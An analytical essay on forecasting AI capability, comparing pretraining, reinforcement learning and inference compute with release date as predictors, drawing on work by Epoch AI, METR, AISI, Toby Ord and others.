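Each whole-numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that another 100-fold increase would take 10^27 FLOP of pretraining compute. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. A graph of capability against training compute would therefore show capability rising from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 as compute fell.

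Pretraining was still working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimated a trend from eight Llama 3 models and used it to predict how much GPT-4.5 would gain from ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5's pretraining cost $200 million and its later training cost $2 million. With reasoning methods, the same $2 million of later training could match its performance after only $20 million of pretraining. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, so a forecaster who looked only at the total would expect a much weaker model.

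According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because reinforcement learning takes a lot of experimentation and specially made training tasks, and experiments on a large model are slow and expensive. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors to release something soon. Although the final training run shrank, OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, with more going to experiments.

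Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning can't remain a small share of training compute if it keeps growing. By one estimate, developers could scale it up tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining after eight months, and scaling it further would then greatly increase the total.

The public evidence on 2026 models is too thin to check this forecast properly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expected larger or better pretraining to explain much of the improvement in Mythos and in an OpenAI model code-named Spud. If he is right, pretraining may have started growing again. But his view is an outsider's guess, and pretraining can improve without more compute.

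### Generating, scoring and updating

In the standard setup in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 math problems per round, or 768 attempts in total. Each attempt can be about 14,000 tokens long, so a round can produce nearly 11 million tokens.

A program then checks each final answer and gives the attempt +1 or −1. For programming problems, it runs the code against tests. Checking takes little compute compared with generating the attempts, although it would take much more if another large model did it.

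Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters according to how each attempt's score compares with the average for the same problem, and sends the updated parameters to the chips that generate the next round of attempts. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, the scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them and the compute used to generate them is wasted. A model can therefore learn very different amounts from two runs with the same compute, depending on how many of the problems are too easy or too hard for it.

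### An S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems. They measured the pass rate, R, on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training, and fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

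For the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest of the run, up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted the results up to 45,000. These forecasts extrapolate compute by factors of 2 and 2.8, compared with 10,000 for OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss.

The fitted values for the longest run were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. They imply the following progress:

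| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 74% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

The model had already made most of its gain by the time the forecast began. The predicted pass rate rose by at most 3 percentage points over the next 50,000 GPU-hours, so even a crude forecast would have had a small error. The forecast was still useful for predicting that training would stay stable and level off near that pass rate, because some other methods broke down much earlier.

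A pretraining-style power law did worse. Fitted to the same run from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours changed the predicted ceiling to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, and the real curve flattened near 0.65. (The fitting program allowed only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, which ruled out the power law's worst answer in advance, but 0.645 is well inside that range.)

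The two formulas agree when compute is far above C_mid. There the S-shaped curve becomes approximately

R ≈ A − D/C^B, where D = (A − R₀) × C_mid^B

which is a power law approaching a ceiling. The exponents are very different, though. In the longest run, doubling the compute near the end removed about two thirds of the remaining gap. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for pretraining, doubling the compute removes only about 10% of the reducible loss. Pass rates and losses are different units, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is more efficient. It does show that one run can use up most of what its method has to offer within a factor of ten or so, while pretraining improves slowly over many orders of magnitude.

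The ceiling also depends on the method and the model. In one early comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The larger model had a ceiling of 0.71 and outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Allowing longer attempts raised the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to achieve half of its gain. A count of reinforcement learning compute is therefore of little use without the model, the method and the length of the attempts.

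Most runs stop before the curve flattens. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the early data with an average R² above 0.99. Forecasts up to twice the fitted compute were reliable for math and for average scores but varied more for coding and planning. The linear law must fail eventually because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but data from the middle of a run can't show when it will fail.

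### What extra inference compute adds

Inference scaling means giving a trained model more compute for each answer. The developer can let the model reason for longer, or run several attempts and choose among them. The results usually appear on a graph with a logarithmic horizontal axis, where a straight line means that each equal gain takes several times more compute than the one before. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* says many people misread these charts and became too excited about o1.

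The gains can still be large. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents with different token limits. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of its cybersecurity tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

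Epoch AI calculated the compute multiplier described in the previous section for reasoning models, using as its baseline a curve fitted to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, o1 performed like a version of GPT-4o with about nine times the pretraining compute. Across three science and math benchmarks and two companies' models, the central estimate for the multiplier was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

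This multiplier depends on the benchmark and on how long the reasoning model is allowed to think, so the same trained model has several values. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a multiplier four times larger on practice problems for the AIME competition than on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models showed almost no gain on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked. The multiplier may also be too low, because the GPT models used for the curve improved in other ways as they grew, which makes compute look more effective than it was.

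### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people overlook the recurring cost of much of this gain. A company pays for training once, but for longer answers every time someone uses the model. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the gains due to training from those due to longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its base model.

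He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the average length of its answers and drew a trend line. The gain from training is the gap between this line and the base model's score at the base model's answer length. The rest of the improvement comes from answers up to about 30 times longer. Both gains are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
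|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI had earlier used the same two models and divided the gain about equally. It credited training with all of the reasoning model's gain over its predecessor when extended thinking was turned off. Even then, the model wrote answers two to three times longer than its predecessor's, which Ord's method corrects for. The analyses also use different units, since Epoch AI divided a compute multiplier and Ord divided percentage points.

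However, Ord's percentages depend on measuring the training gain at the shorter length. The base model had not learned to use an answer 30 times longer. If it gained nothing from the extra length, training would account for all 34 points on MATH Level 5 when both models wrote long answers. Ord agrees that training makes the longer reasoning useful. His figures are a good guide to how the cost of running a model changes, but they can't separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers, because the two work only together.

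Ord also argues that reinforcement learning itself scales poorly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his calculation from two graphs in OpenAI's announcement of o1. Scores on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with a roughly 100-fold increase in inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with the same increase in reinforcement learning compute. The second slope is about half the first, so a rise from 20% to 80% would need a 10,000-fold (100 × 100) increase in reinforcement learning compute.

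That figure is sensitive to small errors in the slope. At 33 points per two orders of magnitude, a gain of 60 points would take 3.6 orders, or about 4,300 times as much compute. Rounding the slope down to exactly half more than doubles that multiple, and Ord had to read the slope from a graph on which OpenAI had left out the numbers on the compute axis.

### The replies

Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for a task that the model can already solve, but it objects to treating the cost as permanent. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach a score of roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell about threefold over those eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year. Epoch AI roughly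 estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability generally falls 5- to 10-fold per year.

Better methods can also make reinforcement learning more efficient. Epoch AI points out that Khatri and colleagues' best method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, an older method, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. This is a fair reason to distrust the 10,000-fold estimate. But the same experiments support part of Ord's case, because the pass rate levelled off and longer attempts were one of the changes that raised the level it reached.

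Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes reserving the term "inference scaling" for gains that require spending a larger fraction of what a human would cost to do the same task. An AI system that moves from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks will use more tokens, but a human would also take longer and cost more. If the AI system's cost stays at the same fraction of the human's, AI labor hasn't become less competitive. The essay suggests that most progress in 2025 probably didn't require a larger fraction, but its graphs use invented data.

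AISI's measurements support the first step of this argument. In cybersecurity and software engineering, the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. The fitted exponents were between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times longer needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The disagreement with Ord depends on how AI costs changed relative to human costs from one model to the next, which these measurements don't show.

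Both sides rely heavily on the first generation of reasoning models. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that, according to OpenAI, o3 already had ten times as much reasoning training as o1. AISI has since found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones, so the share of progress that comes from inference probably changes with each generation.

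### Going beyond the training budget

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) uses the term "compute extrapolation" for a model's ability to use more compute on a task than it did in training. Suppose a model's attempts during reinforcement learning were at most 100,000 tokens long. Without compute extrapolation, the model improves as its reasoning approaches 100,000 tokens and then stops improving, whereas with it, the model keeps improving at a million tokens or more.

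Tillman sets the limit, N, at the point where tasks using no more than N account for 99% of training compute, so that a few unusually long attempts in training don't affect the classification. He then describes compute extrapolation with two numbers, a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. The slope is the actual improvement beyond N divided by the improvement the earlier trend predicts. For example, if a model scores 50% at N and the trend predicts 70% at 100 times N, an actual score of 60% gives a slope of 0.5.

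Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 couldn't make effective use of much more compute per task than they had used in training, and that companies learned to build models that can only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can't easily check this because they don't know how much compute each task used in training. If he is right, a safety test that stops at the training level could miss abilities that appear when a user uses 20 or 1,000 times more compute. Forecasters would then need to know less about the amount of reinforcement learning than about whether the model had learned habits that keep working over longer tasks.

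### Operations, chip-hours and dollars

Operations, chip-hours and dollars are roughly interchangeable measures of pretraining compute, because the chips do similar work throughout and stay busy. They are less interchangeable for text generation, where the chips' arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for memory. To write one token, a chip has to read all of the model's active parameters from memory, but it performs only about two operations with each parameter for every answer it is working on. In training, it can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters. Long answers increase the wait, because the chip also has to read stored information about the earlier tokens.

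Khatri and colleagues used 64 chips to generate attempts and 16 to update the model. If every generated token was also used for training, generation took about 2N operations per token and the update took about 6N. Generation would then account for 25% of the operations but 80% of the chip-hours, and each generating chip would have done only about a twelfth as many operations as each training chip. The gap between the two kinds of chip was probably somewhat smaller, because the method discards some attempts before the update.

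The amount of computation in a chip-hour also varies. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, as many as their own longest run, but DeepSeek used H800 chips and they used the much faster GB200. They also put DeepSeek's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, which seems to be a ratio of chip-hours. If DeepSeek's chips were as idle as those in Khatri and colleagues' setup, the share would be only about 1% when counted in operations.

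Memory can be a better measure than compute of the capacity to run trained models. A report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* uses the supply of high-bandwidth memory to estimate that chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open models.

Counting compute in dollars makes it possible to add up work done on different chips, and to compare the cost of an AI system with that of a person. But prices include profit margins and change quickly. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, while GPT-4o cost $5 and $15. The difference is consistent with GPT-4.5 being a much larger model, but nobody can calculate its size from the price.

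Operations are therefore best for comparing runs of the same kind, and chip-hours are better for working out whether a company has enough hardware. Dollars are best for judging whether a capability is worth using.

### Three ways to draw the graph

The simplest graph plots capability against the sum of pretraining and reinforcement learning compute. This works if an additional operation improves capability by about the same amount in either stage, which isn't the case in Epoch AI's example. Tripling a $2 million budget for later training adds $4 million, while tripling a $200 million budget for pretraining adds $400 million. If both give the same improvement, each dollar added to later training improves capability about 100 times as much. The total becomes more useful as developers increase reinforcement learning and the returns become closer to equal. Including inference in the total makes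 little sense, because a popular model would seem to have needed more compute than an identical model that nobody used.

A second option is to give pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference separate axes. Capability is then a surface, and the two o1 graphs that Ord used are slices through it. This option is the most informative because it can show that one input makes another more useful. But testing four levels of each input means testing 64 combinations, which requires 16 separately trained models. Khatri and colleagues leave a law that combines pretraining compute, model size and reinforcement learning data to future work. A developer could perhaps map a small part of the surface, but outsiders would have to guess most of the training figures.

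Outsiders can more easily compare scores at a fixed cost per task. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, explains that one number describes a model well if its score stops rising at a fairly low cost, but if the score is still rising, the result depends on the cost at which the tester stopped. One can instead fix the score and compare the cost of reaching it, but a model that can never reach that score has no finite cost to compare.

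The token budget can change the measured rate of progress as well as the measured level of capability. AISI estimated that the best recent models, given 2.5 million tokens per task, could complete cybersecurity tasks of about 2 hours at an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, the estimate was 14 hours, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. A forecaster who tested every model at the smaller budget would underestimate both the capability of current models and the speed of improvement.

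Testing each model at several budgets largely solves this problem. The forecaster can then plot one curve per budget against pretraining compute or release date, and report reinforcement learning compute separately where a figure exists. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen very fast, so $10 per task buys far more computation in a later year. To measure how much the models themselves improved, the forecaster has to fix the budget in computation rather than dollars.

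## Does the release date predict capability better than compute?

Release date has predicted the test scores of the best models of their time at least as well as training compute has, and outsiders always know a model's release date. But it predicts well only while the improvements that raise scores continue at their usual pace.

### A direct comparison

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared release date and compute as predictors of capability in 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using six benchmarks that included MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH Level 5. They used scaled compute, which corrects for over-training, and counted only pretraining.

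Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores from release date and from compute, using three methods for each, or six in total. The first method fits an S-shaped curve directly to the scores. The other two first fit a straight line that predicts a model's general ability, then an S-shaped curve that converts ability into a score. One measures ability by the first principal component of the benchmark scores, and the other by the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

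To imitate real forecasting, they used an expanding-window backtest. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of nine or ten, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups.

The first test measured how well each variable alone predicts scores across all the models. Errors are root-mean-square, on a scale where a perfect score is 1, so an error of 0.10 is ten percentage points.

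| Variable | Error, all models |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.068 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Scaled compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Then they tested the six complete methods, counting only the errors on frontier models.

| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through first principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

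Compute clearly predicts capability better than date in the first table, but the best method in the second starts from date. The main reason for the difference is probably that developers release small and large models together. Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same day in July 2024, and they score 115, 125 and 129 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. A curve against date gives all three the same score, while a curve against compute can give them different scores. Restricting the test to frontier models removes most of the small ones. The remaining differences are mostly changes over time, and date reflects better methods as well as larger budgets.

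The evidence for date is thin, though. A model counts as frontier on the date axis if no earlier model scored higher, and on the compute axis if no model with less compute did, so the two columns seem to average errors over partly different models. The route also affects the error more than the variable does. Switching from the principal component to Elo nearly doubles the error for compute, and on the direct route compute predicts slightly better than date.

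Each group also had very few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months. Compute budgets and the pace of research can't change much in that time, so a trend based on release date is unlikely to fail. The backtest is a reason to trust release date for the next few months, but it gives little evidence about the next few years.

### Forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast future scores by using release date to predict Elo rating, and Elo rating to predict score. They couldn't use compute because developers had stopped publishing it for most frontier models.

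One of their targets was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for an agent to fix. For January 2026 they predicted 54% for models run in a simple agent program and 87% for models in the best available programs (85% in the paper's introduction). When they wrote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in their own simple program and 62% in the best public one.

The higher forecast was somewhat too high. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported a score of 80.9%, which was among the best at the start of 2026. The lower forecast was much too low, since the same model solved about 74% of the tasks with a deliberately minimal agent on the benchmark's own leaderboard. The two scores are hard to compare directly because the agent programs differ, but the gap that Pimpale and colleagues expected to persist seems to have mostly closed. They had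 warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for the new reasoning models, which can do more of the planning that the surrounding program used to do.

Part of the six-point miss may come from assuming a perfect score was possible, but the miss is well within the stated uncertainty. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. On RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research skills, their interval for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide is appropriate for such a small sample, but it doesn't help much with planning.

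### Time horizons against date and compute

The best-known trend in capability against release date is METR's, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 170 tasks that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours, and timed people on most of them. They had models attempt the same tasks and fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%.

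They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. It was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3. The horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

An informal regression from 2025 plotted METR's horizons against Epoch AI's compute estimates instead of release date. Ten times the compute was associated with a horizon about 5 times longer. For four GPT models alone, the fit was much tighter and the factor was 3.2. As with other observational curves, both slopes include the effect of better methods. Qwen2-72B, for example, was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer horizon.

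Horizons in these data followed release date more closely than compute. As in the backtest, the choice of models probably explains part of this. METR mostly tests frontier models, and if developers had trained good models of many sizes at the same time, compute would probably have predicted horizons better. The compute axis also adds pretraining compute to reinforcement learning compute as if they were equally effective. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both reasoning models, were above the line through GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

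The person who ran the regression later decided that the data were no longer relevant, because time horizons had begun to rise faster with reasoning models and there were no accurate compute figures for the recent closed ones. The remaining options were a few old GPT models, all trained before this change, and open models, for which nobody had repeated the regression.

### Why past data can't separate the causes

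Even perfect compute figures would leave a deeper problem. Suppose the time horizon is a power of effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the multiplier for better methods. Then

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Growth here means the yearly change in the natural logarithm, and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. A forecaster can observe the growth of the horizon and estimate the growth of C, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, γ and the growth of A. If compute and methods both advance steadily over time, many combinations of γ and the growth of A fit the past equally well. This is an identification problem, and more data of the same kind don't solve it.

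The choice between these combinations doesn't matter if past trends continue, but it matters a great deal if compute growth changes. The table compares four accounts of the past, all of which reproduce a horizon that doubles every 207 days while training compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year. In the two middle rows, methods have improved by a factor of 3 a year. "Halves" means the growth rate halves on a logarithmic scale, so that compute grows by a factor of about 2 a year.

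| What drives the horizon | Gain from 10 times the compute, same methods | Doubling time if compute growth halves | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | None | 207 days | 207 days |
| Compute, and research that doesn't depend on it | 3.0 times | 289 days | 477 days |
| Compute, and research in proportion to it | 3.0 times | 414 days | No further growth |
| Compute alone | 7.1 times | 414 days | No further growth |

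*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found a similar overlap in newer data. In July 2026 scores for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main capability factor. Zhu then removed the part of each benchmark's scores that date could predict. In a subset of 58 models with known compute, this reduced the main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks by 16.5 percentage points. Removing the effects of date and compute together reduced it by only 9.3 points. Adding compute therefore didn't strengthen the correction, probably because later models also tend to be larger. This is weak evidence, because even in the main sample the interval for the fall included zero.

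Estimating γ requires models that differ in compute but not in method or date, which in practice means models from one family. The estimate would distinguish most of the rows in the table. But the two middle rows predict the same gain within a family and differ only in what happens to research when compute growth slows, so choosing between them requires a theory of research.

### A model of what a compute slowdown would do

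Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer such a theory. They start from the equation above, without at first assuming that γ is constant. They then add a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate:

growth of A = k × E^λ / A^β

E is the compute a company uses for experiments, and k, λ and β are positive constants. More experiments speed up research, while a high A slows it down because the easiest improvements are already in use.

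This equation settles into a steady state. If A falls behind, the fraction E^λ/A^β rises and research speeds up. If A gets ahead, research slows down. Growth is steady when the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, which means that λ times the growth of E equals β times the growth of A. Therefore

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's total research compute, so that C and E both grow at the same rate, g. Substituting this into the first equation gives their main result:

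growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, γ must therefore have been constant too, so the horizon is a power law in effective compute. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon, as the third row of the table shows.

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, and found that it grew at nearly the same rate as OpenAI's time horizons, so the factor γ × (1 + λ/β) should be close to 1. They estimate γ at 0.454 from other models, and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Together these give 0.89, which is at least consistent with the growth rates.

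The conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions, however. The most important is that research on methods is limited by compute for experiments and not by the supply of researchers. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do the research and methods improve ever faster without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast would stop applying if one began. Adding human researchers to the model makes less difference. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

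The model also uses the same A at every scale, although Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains were greater in larger runs. And it assumes that new compute immediately leads to better methods and released models.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, then within a model family the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in every family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families.

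Researchers ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does. They estimated the other models' time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, which gave 30 data points in total across about four orders of magnitude. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups, and for 95% when they replaced raw compute with scaled compute. The slope of 0.454 means that ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer if the methods stay the same.

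This is good evidence against the first and last rows of the table, because compute clearly has an effect of its own, and that effect is too small to explain the whole trend. It doesn't distinguish between the middle rows, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other models with a constant γ would pass the same test. Both families are also ordinary language models from 2024, and the slope may well be different for the reasoning models now at the frontier.

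They calculated from the same slope that methods had improved by a factor of 3.5 a year. This estimate is close to the factor of about 3 that Ho and colleagues estimated from loss in 2024, but its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37.

### From 2029 to 2033

To turn the theory into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as *The Information* reported them in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. On these figures, OpenAI's compute grows at about its usual rate until 2028 and then more slowly. For the years after 2030, they extended the growth rate of the last projected year.

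Extending the trend in time projects a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2029, but accounting for the slowdown moves the projection to 2033. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the projected one-month horizon by seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. If growth drops to a third of its old rate in 2028, a milestone due that year isn't delayed, one due in 2029 is delayed by two years, and one due in 2031 is delayed by six.

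The Llama and Qwen points also leveled off slightly for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to decline with compute, the fit improved a little and the projected delays grew. The delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. The slight leveling is weak evidence for adding five years to a forecast.

They describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, which seems right because it applies one company's 2025 plans to a period beginning in 2028, and companies often revise such plans. The proportional rule is more useful than the dates because anyone who expects different spending can put their own estimate into the same formula.

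### The case for extending the line in time

Some forecasters would still extrapolate capability as a straight line over time. They accept that the trend would break if investment stopped completely or if AI systems began to greatly speed up AI research. Otherwise, they expect release date to predict capability better than any model that adjusts for spending.

Their main example is Moore's law, the steady doubling over time of the number of transistors on a chip. The trend held for decades while the industry's spending varied. A forecast of chip progress made in 1990 from yearly revenue and investment would probably have been poor. In one informal comparison of data up to 2010, cumulative investment fitted chip progress much better than yearly investment did, but the calendar year fitted slightly better still.

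One explanation is that much progress has to happen in sequence. Engineers can't build the next generation of tools until the current one works, and more money shortens that wait only a little. Other influences may roughly cancel out. For instance, ideas get harder to find, but better chips help engineers design the next generation of chips.

If a very large cut in investment would break the trend, a moderate cut should slow it. The chip comparison also stops in 2010, and as investment slowed after that, cumulative investment might have been a better predictor than the date. Chips may be a poor analogy, too. Their progress resembles a learning curve, in which an industry becomes more efficient as it produces more units. Chip output grew exponentially, so progress that tracked output also formed a straight line when plotted against time. An AI model's time horizon depends more directly on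 how much compute goes into that model.

Release date and compute give similar forecasts until 2028, because even in Whitfill and colleagues' own scenario, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until then. A real slowdown in that growth would be the first good test of which variable predicts capability better.

### The date trends have changed slope

Predicting capability from release date also requires the trend to keep the same slope, and both of the main trends have become steeper. In Kwa and colleagues' data, o3 was significantly above the long-run line, and models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. The same method gave about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, so the slope depends on the tasks as well as the period. Epoch AI dates the change in METR's trend to October 2024 and estimates that growth became 40% faster. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024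 at 89 days, but a later correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

These differences in doubling time, which depend on where the trend is taken to start, can affect a forecast as much as a compute slowdown. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, so going from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes to one month requires about 6.5 doublings. That would take 3.7 years at 207 days per doubling, 2.6 years at 143 days, and 1.6 years at 89 days.

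The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has also started rising faster. In an analysis with data to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models without reasoning training and another to the record-setting reasoning models. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. Extending the first line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but the best model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.

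Reasoning training is a plausible cause because it added a new way to turn compute into capability, but the timing doesn't match perfectly. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, five months before o1.

The older models' scores also suggest that progress sped up before o1. The record rose by 1.4 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Among models without reasoning training, it then rose by 10 points by the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. The figure of 6 points a year is therefore an average of a nearly flat period and a fast one. The ten models on that line have wide error margins (GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130), so the flat period may be partly noise.

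The newer trend has been linear so far. It reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. That interval accounts for errors in the scores and scatter around the line, but not for the chance of another change in slope, which is how the older line failed.

### The missing compute figures

For recent models, a forecaster often has to use the release date. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined public records for 62 systems up to August 2026. Of these, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both.

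| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 27 | 35 | 62 |
| With a compute estimate | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| With a METR horizon | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| With both | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Few models have both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Outsiders can estimate the compute of open-weight models because the developers publish the parameters, but all the METR horizons in the sample are for closed models. None of the closed models released in 2026 had a compute estimate.

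The audit is a single-author preprint. Its figures add up, but Costa chose the systems and calls them a sample, so the seven shouldn't be taken as a complete count. The figure of zero for open-weight systems is also too low for the whole field, since the informal regression included Qwen2-72B, and Whitfill and colleagues ran METR's tasks on Llama 3.1. The audit may omit such results because Costa used the newer version of METR's measurements. A wider search would therefore find more than seven systems, but probably few or none among the closed frontier models of 2026, which matter most for a forecast.

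The gaps in the compute data aren't random either, since whether a figure exists depends on the company's policy and the year. Statistical methods for filling in missing values usually assume that the missing cases resemble the others after adjusting for known differences. That assumption may not hold here, because the models without compute figures may have used reinforcement learning and inference compute in ways that older models never did.

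Release dates have no such gaps, but the capability measure can change. Seven systems have horizons under both the old and the new version of METR's test. Costa found that a doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. For the same models, a trend that doubles every 207 days on the old scale would double about every 172 days on the new one. Joining old and new measurements without a correction could make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't, or exaggerate a real acceleration.

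Costa proposes retesting a fixed panel of open-weight models whenever a benchmark changes. If the panel included several sizes from each family, it would also provide more of the kind of evidence that Whitfill and colleagues had for only two families. It would still leave out closed frontier models, whose developers already have the compute figures and can test the models themselves.

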